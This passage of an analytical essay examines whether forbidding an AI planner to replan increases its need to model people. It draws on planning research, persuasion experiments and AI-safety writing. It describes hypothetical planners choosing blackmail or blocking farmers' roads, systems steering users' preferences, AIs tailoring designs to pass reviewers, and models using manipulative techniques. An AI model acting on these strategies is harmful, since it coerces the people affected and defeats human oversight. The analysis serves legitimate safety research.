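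More information about the person may not solve this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions don't make simulated people faithful to the individuals they represent, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five ways in which digital twins distort their originals. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) raises a related objection, that simulated answers can resemble real ones without showing how people would respond to a change. A planner needs to predict that response because every offer it makes is a change. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Vivalt's results, which compare forecasts of effects with measured effects.

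A planner that must fix its offers in advance would therefore benefit most from a better model of people when its plan depends on how large groups respond in the near future. But a planner that may replan would benefit from the same forecasts when making its opening offers. Over several years, neither planner is likely to predict much about individuals, and the one that may replan has less need to. If the only information about the ten landowners is that nine in ten similar people accept such an offer, a fixed plan has only a 35 per cent chance of success.

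## What can a planner do instead of predicting better?

The reservoir plan needed all ten landowners because the water would cover every one of their fields. Suppose the company wants to put up ten wind turbines instead, and twelve farms along a ridge would each suit one. The plan is to offer all twelve owners a contract and build wherever somebody signs. If each owner independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, at least ten will sign 89 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the reservoir. The builders need to know who signed, but the planner doesn't, and it has no more information about any owner than before. The drawback is that, about two times in three, the company ends up with one or two contracts it doesn't need.

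A planner can sometimes make up for lost feedback without a better model by choosing a plan that tolerates surprises. It can also attempt less, make the world more predictable, or build some feedback into the plan. These substitutes differ greatly in what the planner gives up and in how dangerous they are.

### Plans that tolerate surprises

A robust plan succeeds across many possible courses of events. *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) demonstrates an extreme case. A flat part is dropped into a tray at a random angle, and a robot tilts the tray in several directions so that the part slides into walls, along them and into corners. For some parts, the right series of tilts always produces the same final angle, even though the robot never looks at the part.

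When the robot tilts the parts, a wall stops every part that slides into it, so parts that started in different places end up in the same one. LaValle, in *Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2020), admits that this may seem absurd, because you would expect a robot without sensors to become less certain of where things are. The tilt works like the "set to 0" action in Touchette and Lloyd's example, which needed no information about the starting state. Erdmann and Mason describe this approach as replacing inquiries about the environment with mechanical decisions.

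Their planner found the tilts with a simple model of how parts slide, and they report that "sometimes the programs work". Thirty years later, in *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) asked how much planning the job needs. They simulated 43 random series of 50 tilts on an L-shaped Allen key, starting each series from 10,000 random positions. In 29 of the series, the key finished in the same small range of positions and angles wherever it started. The quickest random series took eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's planned one. A planner that knew nothing about the key could therefore choose tilts at random and get a working plan about two times in three, though somebody would still have to test it.

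The method can fail when friction is uneven. Mannam and colleagues also ran their quickest series on simulated trays with uneven friction. It worked on 10 of the 13 trays where friction varied slightly, but on none of the 7 where it varied more.

Conformant planning is the AI term for finding a fixed list of actions that works from every possible starting state. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, explain it with Drew McDermott's "bomb in the toilet" puzzle. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. A planner that can't tell which package holds the bomb plans to dunk both. If dunking also clogs the toilet, the plan becomes dunk, flush, dunk. With six packages and one toilet, the plan takes 11 steps, while a planner that knew where the bomb was would need one.

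The planner never learns where the bomb is, but it has to know what each action would do in every possible case. In Smith and Weld's medical example, a patient has one of several diseases, and nobody can find out which. The doctor can prescribe drugs for all of them, but then has to know how the drugs interact, and the patient takes medicine for diseases he doesn't have.

Covering every case also takes a lot of computation. If k independent yes-or-no facts are unknown, there are 2ᵏ possible cases. In the six-package problem, adding one unknown fact unrelated to the bomb increased the running time of Smith and Weld's program from 0.94 to 38 seconds. With two such facts, the program found no plan within five minutes. A program could filter out irrelevant facts first, but Smith and Weld didn't think this would be enough for real problems with many real uncertainties.

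Haslum and Jonsson (*Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, 1999) and Rintanen (*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, 2004) studied how hard it can be to decide whether any plan is certain to reach its goal. The table shows how the worst-case computation grows with the length of the problem's description.

| What the planner can observe | Computation needed | Complexity class |
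|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it knows the starting state and exactly what each action does | Memory grows polynomially | PSPACE |
| Everything | Time grows exponentially | EXP |
| Nothing | Memory grows exponentially | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | Time grows doubly exponentially | 2-EXP |

A planner without observations has to track the set of states the world might be in. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 states, but the number of possible sets of those states has 309 digits. Finding a plan that is certain to succeed may therefore take much more computation under the ban than it would for a planner that can observe everything.

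Most real planners can observe only some things. For them, planning is harder in the worst case with observations than without, because a complete plan has to cover every series of observations that might occur. Choosing one action at a time doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a suitable first action exists exactly when a complete plan does, as the lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning* explain. In practice, a planner that may revise its plan usually acts without a guarantee of success and corrects its mistakes later.

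This extra computation doesn't require better forecasts. Haslum and Jonsson don't give their planner the probabilities of different outcomes. They recommend the approach for processes too complex to model and for situations where other agents act independently. According to Premise 2, these are the cases in which the planner would build a better model. But the approach works only if some plan succeeds in every case. If people will accept a 90 per cent chance of success, the planner needs probabilities. Rintanen notes that no algorithm can then always determine whether a plan without observations exists, unless the plan's length is limited.

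Whether a robust plan is safe depends on what it is robust against. It is fine for a delivery plan to survive a burst water main, but more worrying if a reservoir plan can also survive a court order and a change of council. The ban on replanning was meant to prevent a system from working around people who try to stop it, and a plan that succeeds whatever those people do gets the same result without replanning.

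### Caution, slack and smaller goals

If no plan works in every case, a planner can refuse to do anything it considers too risky, but this can make it too cautious. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a sufficiently complex crowd finds every way forward unsafe, so it stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Yet a feasible path typically exists, according to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013).

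The robot freezes because it doesn't account for how people react to it. Trautman and Krause found that neither its forecasts of where each person will walk nor the uncertainty in them had much to do with the problem. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets oncoming people with half-metre gaps between them. Even with perfect forecasts of where everyone would walk in its absence, it would find no gap wide enough. But most people move over by a few centimetres when something comes towards them.

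As Premise 3 implies, the robot needs a better model of people. The model should include a fact that any pedestrian knows, but it doesn't need profiles of the individuals in the crowd. The ban on replanning doesn't cause freezing, since a robot can freeze while its sensors are working perfectly. But the ban would make freezing more common, because plans look riskier when the robot can't correct them.

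Doing nothing is not always a safe choice for a planner. A robot that freezes in a fire exit could get somebody killed, though in an empty museum it would only be a nuisance. Its owners may also respond to the freezing by raising the level of risk it accepts, which is much easier than improving its model of people but much more dangerous for pedestrians.

Slack is a less drastic form of caution. Suppose each of the van's forty stops adds or saves a random amount of time, with a standard deviation of two minutes. If delays persist without growing, the van's error at the last stop has a standard deviation of about 13 minutes, and a promise to arrive within 25 minutes either side of the stated time will hold about 95 per cent of the time. The customer has to wait in for longer, but the planner doesn't need a better traffic model. If delays instead grow by 20 per cent at each stop, the same calculation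 gives a standard deviation of about three days, which is too large for any practical fixed allowance to cover.

Smaller goals help in a similar way, particularly if people can divide one large project into independent parts. If the water company could store its water in ten separate tanks, one on each farm, it would end up with nine tanks on average. With the reservoir, it gets all of its storage 35 per cent of the time and none otherwise. The tanks might cost more and hold less, but a refusal would lose the company only one tank.

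Lowering the goal and accepting failure are the safest substitutes for better prediction when a failed plan harms only the people who chose to try it. But a planner scored only on its chance of reaching a given goal can't choose a smaller one, because whoever sets the task makes that decision. The company can decide that nine tanks are enough, but if it insists on a full reservoir, the planner has to look for another way to raise its chance of success.

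### Making people easier to predict

The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, and argues that most of the workable ones involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. The danger would then come from searching for a plan that works, even if the AI only gives advice. One reader objected that the same argument would apply to a plan for beating a chess grandmaster, where it obviously fails.

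Another reader then imagined how it might succeed. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can't write down a response to every possible game. If the grandmaster has 30 possible replies at each of 40 moves, the game could go about 10⁵⁹ ways. The oracle could sensibly advise the player to open with the queen's pawn and then ask for another plan. But if it ranks plans purely by their chance of working, it also has to allow for the player becoming overconfident or having a heart attack. So it advises the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about an affair, so he deliberately loses.

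The threat makes the grandmaster's chess almost irrelevant. The oracle has to know one embarrassing fact about him and predict that he will fear exposure, but it no longer has to predict which opening he will play. He was hard to predict because he was free to choose good moves, and the threat takes away that freedom.

In the example, blackmail is attractive because of the ranking, not because of a ban on replanning, since the player may return for further advice. But a ban would make blackmail more attractive. A player who can consult a modern chess program after every move will beat a grandmaster almost every time, so blackmail can add very little to the chance of winning. A player with a fixed list of forty moves will probably reach an illegal one within a few turns, so blackmail would provide nearly the whole chance of winning.

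The same effect appears in the example of the ten landowners. If the company could guarantee all ten signatures by pressuring the landowners, the chance of success would rise by 10 percentage points for the planner that can make a good second offer after each refusal, and by 65 points for the planner with a fixed plan.

A program that searches only through legal chess moves will never propose blackmail, according to another reply to the post. It is harder to restrict a planner that manages a reservoir in this way, because its job includes making offers to people and there is no short list of legal offers.

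There is historical evidence that large plans lead people to simplify what they are planning for. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how German foresters in the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age trees of a single species. Officials could then count the trees and forecast the timber yield from a table. The first generation grew well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had removed undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil healthy, a problem nobody discovered for decades.

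States have done the same to people. Scott's examples include Tanzania, where the government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s. Officials found the villages easier to count and supply, but often placed them beside roads on land poor for farming, and food production fell. Scott thought such schemes did the most damage where an authoritarian state faced people too weak to resist it. His cases show that a planner with enough power may prefer changing a society to understanding it, and that the simplified society may lack something the plan depended on. They don't show that a ban on replanning causes simplification, because these governments could have revised their plans at any time.

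Software can arrive at this solution without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on predicting what users will click can improve its score by changing who uses it and what they like. This is a form of the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast with learning.

In the simplest test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is scored on its squared error. If its guesses didn't affect the numbers, the best guess for both would be zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average total error of 2 per round. Always guessing slightly over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that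 number to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Programs almost never learned this trick under ordinary training, which adjusts a program to reduce its current error. Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned the trick, although the scoring had not changed. This selection can reward a program for improvements that its earlier guesses caused.

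Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Selecting among 20 recommenders improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a weak system could look harmless in testing. The influence on readers was built into the simulation, so the result shows that a change in training can strengthen such an influence, but it doesn't measure how strong the influence is on real readers.

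The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that a program wouldn't benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. A ban on replanning wouldn't remove the incentive either. The programs learned to benefit from such changes through repeated feedback, but a planner whose world model includes how articles affect readers could find the same strategy by simulation, before handing over the plan.

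Changing people in this way may be more dangerous than predicting them better. A planner that models the landowners very well can offer each of them a price they will be glad to accept, and its knowledge does harm only if somebody uses it badly. A plan that works by taking away people's choices harms them whenever it succeeds, and it may not need much knowledge of them. The recommender in the news service was a very small neural network, and a company doesn't need a psychological profile of a farmer to know that he will sell if it blocks his only road. A regulator who looked for dangerous planners by testing how well they understood people could miss both the recommender and the company.

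A planner can sometimes control what people do even when it can't predict it. A contract with a ruinous penalty, signed before the project starts, could force a landowner to sell even after a divorce that no model could have predicted. If people insist on a success rate that forecasting can't achieve, the planner has much to gain from restricting their freedom, including their freedom to object to the plan.

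Appointments, timetables and ordinary contracts make people more predictable, and most people are glad of them. Making people predictable becomes sinister when they don't know what they are agreeing to or can't refuse without being punished. Reviewers can't always tell from a plan whether this is happening. The advice to ask a grandmaster about Madrid looks like small talk to a reviewer who doesn't know about the affair.

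### Letting some feedback back in

A plan can also restore some of the feedback the ban removed. It can contain conditional steps, such as "if the bridge is closed, take the ford", which Smith and Weld call contingency planning, or it can tell the executor to come back for another plan, as the Madrid advice does. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan an advice-giving AI could offer is to turn the AI into an agent. A less obvious plan would lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. Forbidding conditional steps wouldn't entirely keep feedback out of plans, because Haslum and Jonsson show that a plan with no branches can have the same effect as a list of if-then rules when the effects of its actions depend on circumstances. For example, "set the thermostat to 20 degrees" is a single unconditional step, but the thermostat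 then measures and corrects the temperature all day. Such plans take little effort and need less foresight. How safe they are depends on who does the observing. If a capable AI does it, or if the plan brings people back to the planner every hour, the ban has achieved very little.

### When a planner would choose each substitute

The table compares several ways of improving the original reservoir plan. The figures are invented, and they assume that the owners decide independently.

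| Plan | Chance that each owner signs | Owners needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 90% | 10 | 35% |
| Build a smaller reservoir | 90% | 5 | 59% |
| Use a better model to set each offer | 95% | 10 | 60% |
| Offer everybody twice the market price | 97% | 10 | 74% |
| Write two fallback offers into the plan | 97.5% | 10 | 78% |
| Block the farms' access roads until they sell | 99.5% | 10 | 95% |

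A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success will block the roads. It still will if it also has to keep costs down, since blocking them is probably cheaper than paying everybody double. It will choose differently only if people have ruled out that option or if its score includes the harm to the farmers. A planner is most likely to control people when their choices are the main source of uncertainty, it has powerful means of influencing them, and nobody has made it account for the harm to them.

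With coercion ruled out, the planner will choose the fallback offers if the rules allow conditional steps and someone on the spot can see when to use them. Otherwise it will choose the robust plan, provided the company can afford to overpay the owners who would have sold anyway. Robust plans are most attractive when one action has the same result from many starting points, as in the tilting tray, and when spare capacity is cheap. Slack is enough when errors don't multiply. The planner will choose the smaller reservoir only if the company would be content with it, and will recommend doing nothing only if a failed attempt scores worse than no attempt.

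A better model is the natural choice when the company insists on the full reservoir, can't afford to overpay, and may not use conditional steps or force, provided the planner can obtain the knowledge it lacks. These conditions can easily occur together in a competitive business with a tight budget and decent laws. Bans on coercion and hidden branches are also safety measures, so a regulator who imposes them but leaves the company's goal and budget alone will increase the need for better models.

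## Do deeper models of people make a planner more dangerous?

Premise 4 treats a better model of the landowners as a danger, unlike a better map of the valley, which would simply improve the reservoir plan. The fullest argument for this distinction is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by Ramana Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They wanted more research on safe AI that works without human models.

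### The transit system

Suppose engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, some outlandish. The designs look sensible and come with measurements and arguments in their favour. Should the engineers now give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes?

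Kumar and Garrabrant would more readily accept an AI's design if the AI had no human model. By this they mean a model of how people judge things, such as one that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. What people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection. An AI with a human model may propose a design because it is good or because the engineers will like it, and the engineers can't easily tell which, because their own judgement is the test. An AI that knows only about trains and streets can't aim at their approval, so if its design looks good, it probably is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a pupil who has studied past papers instead of the subject may get a high mark, but the mark is weaker evidence of what the pupil knows.

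A review can become much less useful if the AI knows what the reviewers look for. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are sound, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. Then 82 per cent of the designs that pass are sound. If the AI knows what the reviewers look for and 80 per cent of its flawed designs pass, the figure drops to 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without a review.

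Leaving out the human model wouldn't completely solve the problem. Engineers who reject a design will usually adjust the AI and try again, which gradually selects for designs that get past them. If every version has the same hidden flaw and each has a 20 per cent chance of passing, one of the first five will pass about two-thirds of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because the engineers apply it only when they reject a design, whereas an AI with a human model can apply it every time it compares two designs.

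Under a blind handover, people depend heavily on such a review because they can't ask the planner for a correction later. But the ban gives the planner little extra reason to study its reviewers. It mainly gives the planner reason to study the landowners, contractors and voters who will react after execution starts. The argument about audits therefore counts against the ban only as far as understanding those people also helps the planner please its reviewers. It probably helps somewhat, since reviewers are people too, and a council that approves the reservoir also has to keep supporting it for years.

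Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human models make mistakes more harmful. In their toy example, a programming error reverses a system's goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them. An AI that knows people well can also guess which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn modelling into manipulation.

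Two further worries are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and an AI built to predict people might develop a component that pursues its own goals, as people do. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly. Estimating the price at which a farmer will sell a field seems unlikely to create either risk.

### What would be lost without human models?

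The post's example of a transit system shows how hard it is to leave people out, since its designers can hardly specify the job without describing the passengers. Even a puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. People also struggle to write down everything they care about, and an AI that knows nothing about them can't fill in what they forgot. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human models may be the best way to do some jobs, and that it isn't obvious how to use a brilliant theorem prover to make the future better.

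They conclude that developers should probably decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. A ban on replanning achieves neither, because it allows human models but rewards a planner for predicting what people will do, which is different from understanding what they want.

In a conversation with Garrabrant about two years later, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised another drawback of keeping an AI ignorant of people. People can train an AI by judging only its results or by also judging the reasoning behind them. Shah thought that overseeing the reasoning could make AI much safer. But such judgements contain a lot of information about the people who make them, and the AI will pick it up. Keeping the AI ignorant of people therefore means giving up most of this oversight, and the AI may then learn to reason in ways that nobody understands.

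Shah also argued that how much an AI models people depends more on its task than on how it is trained. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that overseeing a physics AI's reasoning might multiply its information about people by ten, while overseeing a sales AI's reasoning might add 1 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the ban on replanning, since with or without it, a planner needs to know little about people to design a physics experiment and a lot to run a sales campaign. Shah favoured steering AI towards jobs like physics and engineering, which would probably do more to limit how much it models people than allowing replanning would.

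By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that people might, with enough work, learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI that thinks about people is doing so to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, most of the harm occurs when a planner begins to model people at all, because its overseers can then no longer rely on the one distinction they could have checked. A ban on replanning would therefore do less damage if it deepened an existing human model than if it created one.

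### Broad knowledge in a narrow job

Drexler reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. In section 21 of his report, he argues that an AI can have wide knowledge of the world and still do a limited job safely. His main example is machine translation. A perfect translator would have to understand people's motives, sports, history and chemistry. Developers train translation systems on enormous amounts of general text, but these systems only turn one piece of text into another. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks ranging from driving cars to "engineering urban transportation systems", though he leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He says the same knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that maximised its profits without limit.

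The translation example is a good reply to the fear that an AI will use its knowledge for some purpose outside its job, but a weaker reply to the worry about audits. A translator with a model of what readers find fluent can produce a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning, and a reader who doesn't know the original language won't notice. For such problems, Drexler suggests using several AI systems with different designs and information, some to propose answers and others to criticize them. The critics could restore some of the independence that human reviewers lose, provided they don't share the proposers' blind spots.

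Drexler proposes models of people's approval that would learn from sources such as news, novels and court records. They could reject a plan to block the farmers' roads before anyone carried it out. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a dangerous human model is almost the same: an accurate model of people's approval. Such a model could protect people or help to fool them, depending largely on whether the planner can search for plans that satisfy it. A separate program that checks the finished plan is much safer than one the planner can consult a million times while writing it.

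Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. You can know that farmers would hate to have their roads blocked without knowing which of them will sell. A planner that can't replan mostly needs to predict events, so the ban creates less demand for knowing what people would approve of, which is the knowledge that makes plans safer.

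### Knowledge, skill, access and motive

A planner needs skill, access and a reason to manipulate people, not just knowledge of them. The step from knowledge to danger in premise 4 leaves out the other three. Someone who has lived next door to a farmer for forty years may know exactly why he won't sell but have no talent for changing his mind, while a good salesman may be able to change it knowing almost nothing about him. Either would have to speak or write to the farmer, and the neighbour may not want to.

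The ban on replanning may increase what the planner knows, through any of the three pressures on training, computation and developers described earlier. The planner's skill could also increase if developers train it on plans that depend on persuading people. But the ban reduces its access to people, because it can't answer a farmer's objections or try a new argument when the last one fails. The planner can still reach people through the plan, which its reviewers read and which may contain letters for the farmers. And if the executor is a chatbot that negotiates with the farmers, that conversation still takes place, but without the planner.

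The ban can strengthen a motive the planner already has, as it made blackmail more useful to the player facing the grandmaster, but it doesn't directly create one. Drexler describes a way of scoring advice that removes one motive. Suppose the council is 50 per cent likely to accept plan A, which would work 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent likely to accept plan B, which would work 60 per cent of the time. A planner scored on results will prefer B, because B's overall chance of success is 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6) and A's is 40 per cent (0.5 × 0.8). It will also gain by hiding a plan's drawbacks from the council. If its score instead assumes that the council accepts the plan, it will prefer A and gain nothing by influencing the decision.

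This method works for the council but not for the landowners, because the plan needs the landowners' agreement to succeed. If the planner's score assumed that every landowner would sign, it could offer each of them a pound and still score well. So the method removes the planner's motive to manipulate the people it advises, but the ban on replanning mostly increases its need to predict everyone else. Drexler also warns that competition may favour advisers that clients find seductive over advisers that are right.

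### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on skill. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

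The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group.

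| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for years.

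The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of roughly the debaters' length at their speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion with an R² of 0.89. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell which partners were giving false information.

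Slowing the AI reduced its access to people without changing what it knew about them, which removed its entire advantage over the experts. That is encouraging for the ban, which also restricts access. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and a written plan can also contain many claims. Reviewers who receive 300 pages of supporting evidence may be as easily swayed as someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes, though these experiments didn't test that.

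The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations disappeared after about four and a half months. A reservoir takes years to build, so a planner that wins people over at the start will probably lose most of them before the end. If it can't replan, it has to schedule further persuasion in advance, without knowing whose support will have lapsed. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

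These results come from paid volunteers who had little at stake. Moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting a farmer to leave the house he was born in.

How much a system manipulates people can change while its knowledge stays the same. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting somebody to support a policy or choose a particular investment. In some conversations they also told it to use manipulative techniques, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In others they told it not to deceive anyone. They counted the techniques in the public policy conversations and found them in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies with the instruction to manipulate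 and 8.8 per cent without it.

The extra manipulation often didn't make the model more persuasive. On public policy, talking to the model influenced people more than reading one-sided cards did, but the manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other. On money, it was better at strengthening people's existing views, but not at reversing them or getting people to invest. On health supplements, it changed more people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds, so developers should test the two separately.

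For a planner, the 8.8 per cent is the more worrying figure. The model was given only a goal and an instruction to be honest, but it used these techniques in about one reply in eleven. Forbidding such a system to replan would not remove the goal or this tendency.

### Does it help to know the individual?

Premise 4 would be much stronger if detailed knowledge of individuals made an AI far more persuasive. The largest test, reported by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Personalising the messages or using a larger model mattered less than further training for persuasion, which increased the models' effect by up to 51 per cent, or better prompts, which increased it by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made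 them less accurate.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can work better than generic ones, but that other large studies found little gain over a good generic prompt. Evidence was also scarce until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalised an AI's messages.

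Part of the disagreement may come from using one word for several methods. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which also calls the findings conflicting, describes three methods that are commonly distinguished. A message can signal that it was written specially for the reader, tell readers something about themselves, or address whatever determines their behaviour. Putting a farmer's name at the top of a letter takes no insight, but addressing his real reason for refusing may take a great deal. A study of the first method therefore provides little evidence about the third.

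Tailoring a message to a wrong model of a person can be worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader's own group, appeals tailored to a different group, and generic appeals. The correctly tailored appeals raised more than the generic ones in one of two studies, while the wrongly tailored ones did worst in both.

This gives a planner that can't replan a reason to avoid tailoring unless its model of people is good. Suppose a generic letter persuades 50 per cent of farmers, a correctly tailored letter 55 per cent, and a wrongly tailored one 40 per cent. Tailoring then helps only if the planner is right about more than two farmers in three. If it could see the replies, it might recover from a bad guess with a second letter. Without them, it can either learn more about the farmers or send everybody the same letter,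 which gives up at most five percentage points.

However, personal knowledge is useful for blackmail as well as persuasion. Experiments on political opinions can't measure this danger, because no ethics committee would let researchers blackmail participants.

### What language models already know

A planner built on a language model starts with a lot of information about people, because people wrote its training text. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Since then, the most capable AI systems have been developed mainly from text. If a planner built on a language model already has a deep model of people, forbidding it to replan may add very little danger.

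The evidence on persuasion supports this objection. Hackenburg and colleagues only prompted general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models that forecast the results of economic trials in Vivalt's study were also general-purpose. In both cases, the models already had broad abilities to predict or influence people without any ban on replanning. Garrabrant's line between AI that models people and AI that doesn't would not help with these systems either, since they already model people.

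But a model that already knows a great deal can still become more skilled. The models in the 2025 experiments had all learned from human text, and further training still made them up to 50% more persuasive. If developers responded to a ban on replanning by rewarding plans that succeed without revision, and many of those plans depended on persuading people, training could produce a similar gain in skill.

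The objection is also weaker for planners that don't start from human text. A program that learned to route vans from maps and traffic records may have no real model of people. If its developers forbid it to reroute and then add records of when each customer is at home, they will have given it a model of people.

General text also contains little about most individuals. A language model may know how farmers usually react to a reservoir, but it won't know that one of these ten is getting divorced or that another owes money to his brother. A company that must fix its offers in advance has a reason to find out. It could buy data or ask the neighbours, and the information would stay in its files whatever happened to the planner.

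## What danger does the ban remove, and can the same be had at less cost?

A ban on replanning that gives a company reason to collect files on its neighbours is worth having only if it prevents something worse. Suppose the reservoir planner could watch the project and change the plan every day. If the village downstream went to court, the planner could move the work to a part of the valley that the case didn't cover. If the council tried to halt construction, the planner could look for a councillor who might change sides. If its first letter to the farmers failed, it could try forty others and keep using whichever worked best.

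Once a planner hands over a fixed plan, it has no run-time agency, which is the power to observe, adapt and persist towards a goal while its actions take effect. It can't get round an obstacle it didn't foresee, respond to people who try to stop it, or learn by trial and error during the project. It can only write responses into the plan beforehand, where a reviewer might find them.

### The case for restricting feedback

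Worley's argument in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* is mainly about how AI systems get improved. If someone else has to improve an open-loop paperclip machine, they can first ask whether improving it is a good idea. Worley compares this with nuclear weapons, where an automatic launch system is potentially much more dangerous than one that leaves the final decision to a person. He proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no person in the loop, above all on AI that improves itself or trains other AI.

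Worley claims only a modest benefit for the moratorium. A closed-loop system might pass for an open-loop one until it was too capable to control, and open-loop systems could still become dangerous as people improved them. His estimate that the moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer" is a guess. When a reader objected that the proposal gets its safety by crippling AI, Worley replied that most AI safety policies do, and that governments might choose to reduce capabilities.

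His moratorium would allow a planner that people consult every morning, because a person decides each time whether to continue. The argument therefore supports replanning on request about as well as it supports a blind handover.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that feedback makes AI more powerful for a different reason, which is that systems that act can choose their data and so learn better. Suppose the parking spaces outside the pharmacy fill up at the same minute every morning, between eight and ten, and the depot wants to know when. A program that decides when the van calls can start at nine and halve the remaining interval each day, so it finds the minute in seven visits. A program that learns from visits at random times would typically need more than a hundred. Gwern's own examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.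 It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

A system that can experiment on people might get past inspectors in a way none of its developers had imagined, so preventing such experiments removes a real danger. But experiments are also one of the best ways to build a world model, and the strictest blind handover takes them away while making the planner need a better model. Gwern notes that ignorance is dangerous too, because a system that has learned only from records of expert behaviour may fail badly outside routine use.

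### Persistence

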